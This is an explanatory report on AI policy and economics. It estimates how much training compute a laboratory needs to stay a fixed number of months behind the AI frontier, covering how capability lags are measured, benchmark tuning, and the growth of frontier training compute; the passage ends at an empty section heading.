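# How much computing power it takes to stay a fixed number of months behind the AI frontier

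## What it means to follow the AI frontier at a fixed distance in time

The frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, including unreleased ones. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build these models. A follower is a laboratory that aims to match what the frontier could do some months earlier. Its lag (τ) is the number of years between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. If the follower gets there six months after the frontier, τ is 0.5.

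The computing power a follower needs depends on two rates. Frontier laboratories put more computation into their models each year, which raises the capability a follower must match. The factor by which that computation grows each year is compute growth (g). Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and the factor by which the requirement falls each year is the efficiency gain (a).

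### Compute, efficiency and price

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. Each arithmetic operation this takes is one FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the safety report's estimate that the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, take the peak speed of an Nvidia H800 chip as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and assume that most kinds of training use 15 to 35 percent of it. At 30 percent of peak speed, 50,000 of these chips would need about eleven weeks to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

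Those eleven weeks would cover only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. This run includes post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant or problem-solver. Before the final run, developers also use compute to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that other models write) and train models they never release. R&D compute is the total, including final runs. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which roughly $500 million went to final runs. A follower that can learn from the leaders which ideas work may skip many of the experiments, though Denain and Wu's evidence from three companies is not enough to establish how many.

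The efficiency gain comes from better algorithms and better data. With a = 3, a capability that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 3 × 10²⁵ this year and 10²⁵ next year. The real value of a is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. It is the number of FLOP a result would have taken if methods had not improved, so it allows runs from different years to be compared. With a = 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today counts as 9 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP by the standard of two years ago.

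Price-performance (h) is the factor by which computing power per dollar grows each year. Epoch AI (2026) finds growth of 49 percent a year for AI chips since 2023, after inflation, so $100 million now buys what $149 million bought a year earlier. Price-performance improves because chips' speed rises faster than their price. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but does roughly 200 times the work, and Epoch AI calculates that it is about 37 times more cost-effective. Cheaper computing lowers a follower's costs but not the number of FLOP it needs, while a higher efficiency gain lowers both.

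### Why a laboratory would choose to follow

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model at the time, and to Fable, a more limited version for the public. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly. Washington later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how much other countries' access depends on American decisions.

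In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe such countries as facing a choice between dependency and weakness. They can adopt American or Chinese systems on the owner's terms, or hold back and let their economies and armed forces fall behind. The paper proposes a joint laboratory as a way to avoid both. Pooling makes economic sense because the cost of training a model does not rise with the number of people who later use it, so ten countries can split one training bill.

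Matching the frontier would be expensive even with pooled resources. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives a rough approximation of $500 billion over four years for the cost of a middle-power project that competes at the frontier. OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

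Following the frontier is the more modest option. *Against Comparative Advantage* treats a state-backed laboratory as an "always-on fallback" for times when access to American models is severely limited. The fallback would also help in normal times, since a country with a decent alternative can bargain harder over price and terms. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to reach the frontier, but they also say that it "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence".

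Analysts disagree about whether second-best is good enough. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that the effects of even a permanent two-month lag could compound, as users of frontier models take the easy research results and efficiency gains first. Abecassis and colleagues reject fast-following as a substitute for their project, partly because leaders earn revenue that pays for their next models, while followers need continuous subsidies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by contrast, argues that if followers stay competitive, the stakes of the frontier race may fall for many countries.

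Much of this disagreement stems from differences in what the model is for. A ministry that wants help drafting letters loses little by using capabilities several months behind the frontier, but a cyber-defence agency may lose a great deal if its attacker has the latest model. *Against Comparative Advantage* singles out national security and winner-take-most markets as areas where small gaps are harmful. A funder therefore has to decide how much lag is acceptable for the intended use before anyone calculates what staying that close would cost.

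### What a stated lag has to specify

A target of staying "six months behind" the frontier, unlike the vaguer "near the frontier", is one that a treasury can cost and an auditor can check, provided the laboratory defines what it means by the phrase.

Measuring a lag behind the AI frontier requires specifying which models and which capabilities count. In the summer of 2026, a laboratory six months behind Fable would have been further behind Mythos, which only selected institutions could use, and further still behind anything Anthropic had not announced. Abecassis and colleagues put open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, more than six months behind closed ones in one passage, and only three months behind "in certain capabilities" in another. Both can be true because the gap can vary by capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in cyber capabilities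 at six to seven months.

How far behind a follower is also depends on when the gap is measured, because new models arrive at intervals. Suppose a follower releases one model a year, each matching the frontier of six months before. On release day its users are six months behind. On the day before the next release they are still using the old model and are eighteen months behind. Never falling more than six months behind is therefore much harder than being six months behind at release. Because an emergency could come at any time, a country that wants a fallback for emergencies presumably cares about the harder target.

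### Fixed capability, fixed lag, fixed budget

Proposals for public laboratories tend to run three goals together.

One goal is to reach a fixed capability. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue for "AI latency", by analogy with countries such as Japan that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have not. Europe would keep the people, data and computing power needed to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis. If "good enough" means a definite list of tasks, the target does not change, and the laboratory can wait for the cost of reaching it to fall.

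Staying a fixed time behind the frontier is different, because the target moves at the pace the leaders set. The laboratory has to reach a new level every year to keep its promise.

Under a fixed budget, the funder decides how much to spend and accepts whatever capability that buys. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, which proposes a European AI laboratory modelled on the particle-physics centre CERN, estimates that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion. That budget doesn't determine how far behind the frontier the laboratory would be, because the lag depends on what the leading developers do in the meantime, which the funder can't control.

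One goal can easily turn into another. If the emergency model in Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan has to replace whatever businesses and ministries are using when the crisis comes, people will judge it against that year's frontier, and the goal will change from a fixed capability to a fixed lag. Leicht's $500 billion was the price of parity, but if a parliament approved that sum and then declined to revise it, the goal would become a fixed budget. Each goal gives a different cost curve over the years, so a figure calculated for one is no guide to the others.

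### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs will not necessarily let followers catch up eventually. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), published in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, explains why. It adapts an argument about data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020).

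In the model, hardware turns an investment i, in dollars, into a compute budget b = f_h(i), in FLOP, and algorithms turn that budget into performance p = f_a(b). An investment of i therefore buys performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve with time. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. Hardware and algorithms together cut the cost by a factor of nearly four a year.

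Such progress shifts the whole curve on a graph of performance against investment. The sideways shift is the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The upward shift is the performance effect, meaning that a given investment achieves higher performance. Both effects describe the same shift in the curve, so neither can happen without the other.

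As an invented example, suppose the cost of training any given capability falls by a factor of four each year, and capability X costs $1,600 million to train in year 0. A large investor spends $400 million a year on training, a follower $100 million and a university group $25 million, and these budgets stay constant. The last three columns of the table show how much it would cost, at year-0 prices and with year-0 methods, to train what each budget can train in a given year. An actor has capability X once its figure reaches 1,600.

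| Year | Cost of X ($ million) | Large investor | Follower | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 400 | **1,600** | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 6,400 | **1,600** | 400 |
| 3 | 25 | 25,600 | 6,400 | **1,600** |

The access effect is the falling cost of X, which even the university group can afford by year 3. The performance effect shows in the large investor's column, where the level reached is sixteen times X by the time the university group has X. Everyone improves, but the gaps between them do not narrow, and the follower stays exactly one year behind throughout.

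Pilz and colleagues expect that large investors will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, because they reach high performance first. A follower therefore works with capabilities whose hazards others have had some time to discover, although the leaders may not share what they found.

The result depends on simplifying assumptions. Heim and Pilz state them in a footnote to *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, and the paper itself later relaxes them. The least realistic assumption is constant investment. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders. If the large investor in the example doubles its spending every year while the follower stays at $100 million, the follower's lag grows from twelve months in year 1 to sixteen months in year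 2 and twenty months in year 3, even though the follower still improves fourfold every year.

It is also doubtful that followers have equal access to new methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A follower that has to rediscover unpublished methods gets the efficiency gain late. Epoch AI points out that some improvements may also save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, which would favour whoever trains the largest models.

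Other departures from the model help the follower. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves, but real followers can start from open-weight models or train on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Some tasks also have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and more spending can't improve that much. On such tasks, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so the follower catches up.

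## Measuring how many months behind a follower is

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V4 Pro. It was about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and put the lag at about eight months. If a funder had paid for a model "six months behind", V4 Pro would have met the contract under DeepSeek's tests but not under CAISI's.

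The computing budget depends on which lag is used, because a shorter lag means matching a more recent model that took more computing power to train. Almost all published lags leave out models that the leaders have not released, so they measure only the distance to the public frontier.

### Putting models on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model, usually by the percentage it solves. No single benchmark can track the frontier for long, because good models soon solve nearly all of its tasks. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks, old and new, often using item response theory, a method from exam design.

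CAISI assigns each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best reproduce all the observed results. Because it estimates capabilities and difficulties together, it can compare models that weren't tested on exactly the same tasks.

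On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 percent of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning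 models have gained 6 points a year.

A model's ECI score can change even when the model does not, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data. A contract that required the follower to reach a fixed ECI score would therefore have an unstable target. A safer contract would name a reference model and require the follower to match it on the current version of the index.

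### Gaps in points and gaps in months

On a chart of scores against dates, the frontier's line rises in steps, one for each record-breaking model. The follower's line also rises in steps, below and to the right. The gap in points is the vertical distance between the lines on a given day. The lag is the horizontal distance, which is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's present score.

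On 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model on the ECI was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 151.6 points. The public frontier was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4, so the gap was 7.8 points. The frontier first passed Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier from about 150 to 153.5. The lag on 28 May was therefore 191 days, or 6.3 months.

When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the lag was only 153 days. A lag grows between releases, so if a follower releases a model every T months, and each is ℓ months behind on release day, the follower is ℓ + T/2 months behind on average. With ℓ = 3 and T = 4, a follower that advertises a three-month lag is five months behind on average.

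### What the published measurements found

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the public frontier from January 2023 to October 2025. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average gap in scores was 7 points. Epoch AI averaged the lag over score levels and counted a follower as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for part of 2024.

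Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average was four months and 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag was never less than four months and reached 14 before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. The average is twice the 3.5-month lag for open-weight models over almost the same period, which is odd because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. American open-weight models such as Llama account for some of the difference, since they count as followers only in the open-weight comparison. Differences in the measurement rules probably account for much of the rest. The Chinese figure treats scores as equal only if they are within one point, and it averages over days, so a long wait at one level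 has a large effect on the average.

The newest figures use a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the public frontier when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, puts the gap at five ECI points as of 1 September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report also estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take humans.

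It is unclear whether followers are catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took about 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The paper finds that the time halves with each era, but three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks for each era themselves.

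A funder would be unwise to plan on the lag closing by itself. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the shrinking lag on one popular index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, until it reached zero on that date. Dborin was skeptical of the result because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still three months behind on Raschka's measure.

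### Why eight points came out as four months

The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain that much (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9), but Epoch AI's figure for the average lag over the same days was four months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for ties. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. If the open-weight model beats an earlier frontier model in at least 5 percent of the resamples, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. A follower can therefore count as matching a model that is probably better. When Epoch AI requires a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rises from four months to six.

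Suppose the rule counts a follower as level with any model that scores up to three points higher. Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, is then level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and led until 5 February 2026. Its lag is measured from February instead of November, which reduces its lag on 28 May from 6.3 months to 3.7.

The tie rule also has the side effect of favoring followers that have taken few benchmarks. Their scores are less certain, so it is easier for them to outscore a better model in 5 percent of the resamples. As a result, a follower with patchy results can look closer to the frontier than a thoroughly tested one.

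Jumps in the frontier can explain the remaining month or so. On 22 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months of progress at the average pace, but the lag grew by only one day, to 5.1 months. After a jump, the gap in points is large relative to the lag, and the lag catches up while the frontier isn't advancing. These effects should roughly cancel over many releases, but may not over five months. Sampling error could also explain the difference, since the low end of the interval for the gap is 7 points, or six months of progress.

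The October 2025 method could also widen the discrepancy because it averaged the lag only over score levels that open-weight models had already reached. A recent leap by the frontier would have immediately increased the gap in points, but could not affect the measured lag until open-weight models reached the new scores.

The strict figure of six months is the better starting point for a compute budget, because the budget has to cover training a model that equals the earlier frontier. A model that only might equal it takes less compute to train.

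### How the choice of tasks changes the lag

A composite index can hide large differences between fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how well open-weight and closed models can break into computer systems. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test one skill. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Through most of 2025, AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, so the gap on short tasks is now below that range and the gap on the long attack is near its low end.

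In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that figure is for the successor model GLM-5.3 on a separate cyber index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release, but The Decoder reports that it trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

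Two models have been through enough different tests to compare directly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind at release and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it. The table compares these results with the developers' own claims and the British results, and gives every lag in months behind publicly released models.

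| Yardstick | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | 2 | 2 at most |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (UK) | 5 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack (UK) | over 7 | almost 7 |
| US government's full set of tests | 8 | 6 |

Which model was closer to the frontier at release also depends on the yardstick. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads on the commercial index, but GLM-5.2 leads on all the government tests. A contract should name the yardstick closest to the model's intended use. For cyber defence that is a test of long attacks, even though it makes the target harder to meet.

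### Tuning to benchmarks

Followers tend to be closest to the frontier on benchmarks whose questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The most likely reason is tuning. Cloutier and colleagues note that a developer can easily raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on tasks that closely mimic the benchmark. The score then rises by more than the ability it is meant to measure. If tuning adds b points to a follower's ECI score while the frontier gains 14 points a year, the measured lag shrinks by b/14 years. Three points of tuning would shorten the measured lag by about two and a half months without making the model more useful.

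Leading laboratories can tune their models too, so tuning shortens the measured lag only if followers do more of it. Epoch AI thinks followers plausibly do, and gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to better products around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

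An auditor can look for tuning by comparing results on a public test and a private test of the same skill. For software engineering, CAISI used SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, and PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5, and 42 percent on PortBench, 36 points below. The tests require different kinds of programming, so tuning may not explain all of the widening, but a gap that grows this much is a reason to distrust the public score. CAISI's maths tests can't be used for this comparison because both models solve more than 95 percent of the problems, which leaves little room for a difference.

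The choice of tests can inflate a model's results as much as tuning does. A developer can run thirty benchmarks and publish only the ten with the best results. CAISI guarded against this in its evaluation of V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance. A funder could likewise have an outside body choose the tests before training ends and hold some back.

Private tests can also make a follower look worse than it is. Some evaluators run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there would lower the scores. Some leading laboratories have also had access to questions from supposedly private benchmarks, which would raise their scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on a public science test. A faulty set-up is therefore unlikely to explain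 CAISI's finding that V4 Pro is eight months behind.

### Unreleased models and training dates

Leaders finish models well before the public can use them. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after finishing its training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. Followers also have delays, so the lag between finished models is the lag between releases, plus the leader's delay, minus the follower's.

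Amazon Ergo was 175 days, or just under six months, behind Fable 5 by release dates. If Anthropic had that level of capability 114 days before releasing Fable 5, and Amazon held Ergo back for 30 days, the lag between finished models was 259 days, or about eight and a half months.

Counting only public models can miss the date when the frontier reached a capability, because some models never reach the general public. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, so that they could repair software before attackers had similar tools. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyber exploits on its own. The follower had taken at most five months to acquire this kind of ability, though not necessarily at the same level.

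How much a restricted model adds to the gap depends on the task. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, and GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in the comparison, scored 41 percent. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, scored 57 percent, so including it nearly doubles the gap, from 20 points to 36. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored only two points more than GPT-5.5, so including it hardly changes the gap.

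Nobody outside the leading companies can measure the lag behind models that remain secret. A contract can therefore hold a laboratory only to a lag behind released models, and a funder who cares about the true frontier has to allow for the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose the leaders take four months to release a finished model and the follower takes one. To finish training twelve months after the leaders, the follower has to release its model nine months after they release theirs.

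## Estimating how fast frontier training compute grows

After choosing a lag, a funder needs to know how fast frontier training compute grows (g). The leading laboratories rarely disclose their models' training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it before they can measure its growth.

### Estimating the compute of a single model

If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of training data, the estimate is a multiplication:

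training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments the model reads during training, including repeats. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains why training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes four more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count.

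If the size or the data is secret, the hardware gives a second route:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At one-third utilisation, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

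When outsiders know neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would explain the model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they also spend a lot of compute while answering.

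All these estimates have wide error bands. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is a factor of 3 either way for its best estimates, a factor of 10 for the middle group and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. Two methods can also give very different results for the same model, as they do for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-4.5 used only slightly less training compute than xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

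Errors in compute estimates affect the estimated annual growth rate, g, less than they affect the estimated size of any one run. If every estimate is three times too high, g does not change. If only the latest estimate is three times too high and the first model is six years older, g is too high by a factor of 3^(1/6), or about 1.2, so a true rate of 4.2 would be estimated as about 5.

### Fivefold growth since 2020

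Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. The estimate covers models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute has doubled every 5.2 months, for a total increase of roughly 10,000×. Across AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates slightly slower growth of 4.4× a year since 2010.

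Developers achieved this by using more chips, using faster chips and training for longer. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a run has grown 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and the length of the run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because developers disclose different details for different models. Among models for which all three numbers are available, the product grew 4.3× a year.

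Epoch AI has little information on closed frontier models released after early 2025, and none on models that the laboratories never released. The 5× growth estimate therefore describes 2020 to 2024 well but is a weaker guide to what the leading laboratories are doing now.

### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Until 2025, OpenAI used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT. But it probably used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

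The explanation is post-training. Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. By that estimate, a model that would have needed 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training now needed 10 and 1, so the total fell from 101 units to 11.

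OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better model. But that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have occupied about half of them for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed the chips for experiments and for serving users.

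Like OpenAI, other companies held back on training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, or growth of under 1.6× a year. The 5× trend continued because the largest runs often did not produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was a very large run but did not clearly beat its rivals. A follower has to match the best models, so 5× overstates the compute growth it had to keep up with in those years. The leaders' gains from better post-training should be counted in the efficiency gain (a) instead.

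Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Scaling up post-training took little extra compute only because it started so small. Post-training compute was growing up to tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would go from 1 percent of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. From then on, a laboratory that wanted to triple its post-training compute would have to double the compute for its whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5, especially as OpenAI had large new data centres on the way. It had some doubt because good training data and practice tasks might run short before chips did.

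### The largest run of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's largest training run so far produced the model, using more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. OpenAI has not published how many FLOP the training used, but the hardware formula gives a usable estimate.

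A Grace Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. *GPT 6*, an unofficial tracking page, dates the pre-training from about January to about July 2026. Running 100,000 of these GPUs at full speed for six months would produce 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The total would be 2 × 10²⁷ at 50 percent utilisation, 1.2 × 10²⁷ at 30 percent, and 0.6 × 10²⁷ at 15 percent, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range.

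The site was big enough for this. According to Epoch AI's data-centre records, it had the computing power of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips in late December 2025, which is what 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs provide. The total could be higher than 1.2 × 10²⁷, because post-training used additional compute and the chips run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. It could also be lower if OpenAI did not use all the chips for the full six months.

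The best available figure for the largest training run of 2026 is 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic and Google may have matched or exceeded it without disclosing it. That is more than twice the compute used for Grok 4, the previous record among known runs. The run also came sooner than You expected, since in 2025 he thought nobody would do a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

Training compute grew more slowly from earlier models to Astra than the trend of 5× a year. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, which implies growth of 3.7× a year since then. The rate is 3.2× measured from GPT-4 in March 2023 and 2.1× measured from Grok 4 in July 2025. The last figure deserves little weight because a threefold error in the Astra estimate would change it by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of only 1.2 for the rate since GPT-3.

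### Runs, fleets and world supply

The history of single training runs suggests a g of about 5 for the coming years, while the growth of a leading laboratory's whole fleet (all the chips it owns or rents) suggests about 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's power capacity, which the company disclosed, tripled in each of those years, and newer chips did more work per watt.

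Fleet figures are useful because a laboratory can't easily hide gigawatts of electricity use, but they also include compute unrelated to training. About half of OpenAI's fleet went to serving users in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, so the compute available for R&D grew more slowly than the fleet did.

The growth looks set to continue through 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would grow their computing power by about another 4× during the year. By Epoch AI's November figures, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI's plans suggest slower growth after that. It forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, and if that means 12, its power capacity will have grown 2.5× a year from the end of 2025.

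Growth in world chip supply gives the lowest of the three values. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, after a jump of roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia releases Rubin, its next generation of chips.

The 2.5× figure is the yearly growth in sales of new chips, but laboratories train on all the chips accumulated so far. That stock tripled in 2025 because the chips sold that year far outnumbered the older ones. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

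### Why the leaders cannot outgrow supply for ever

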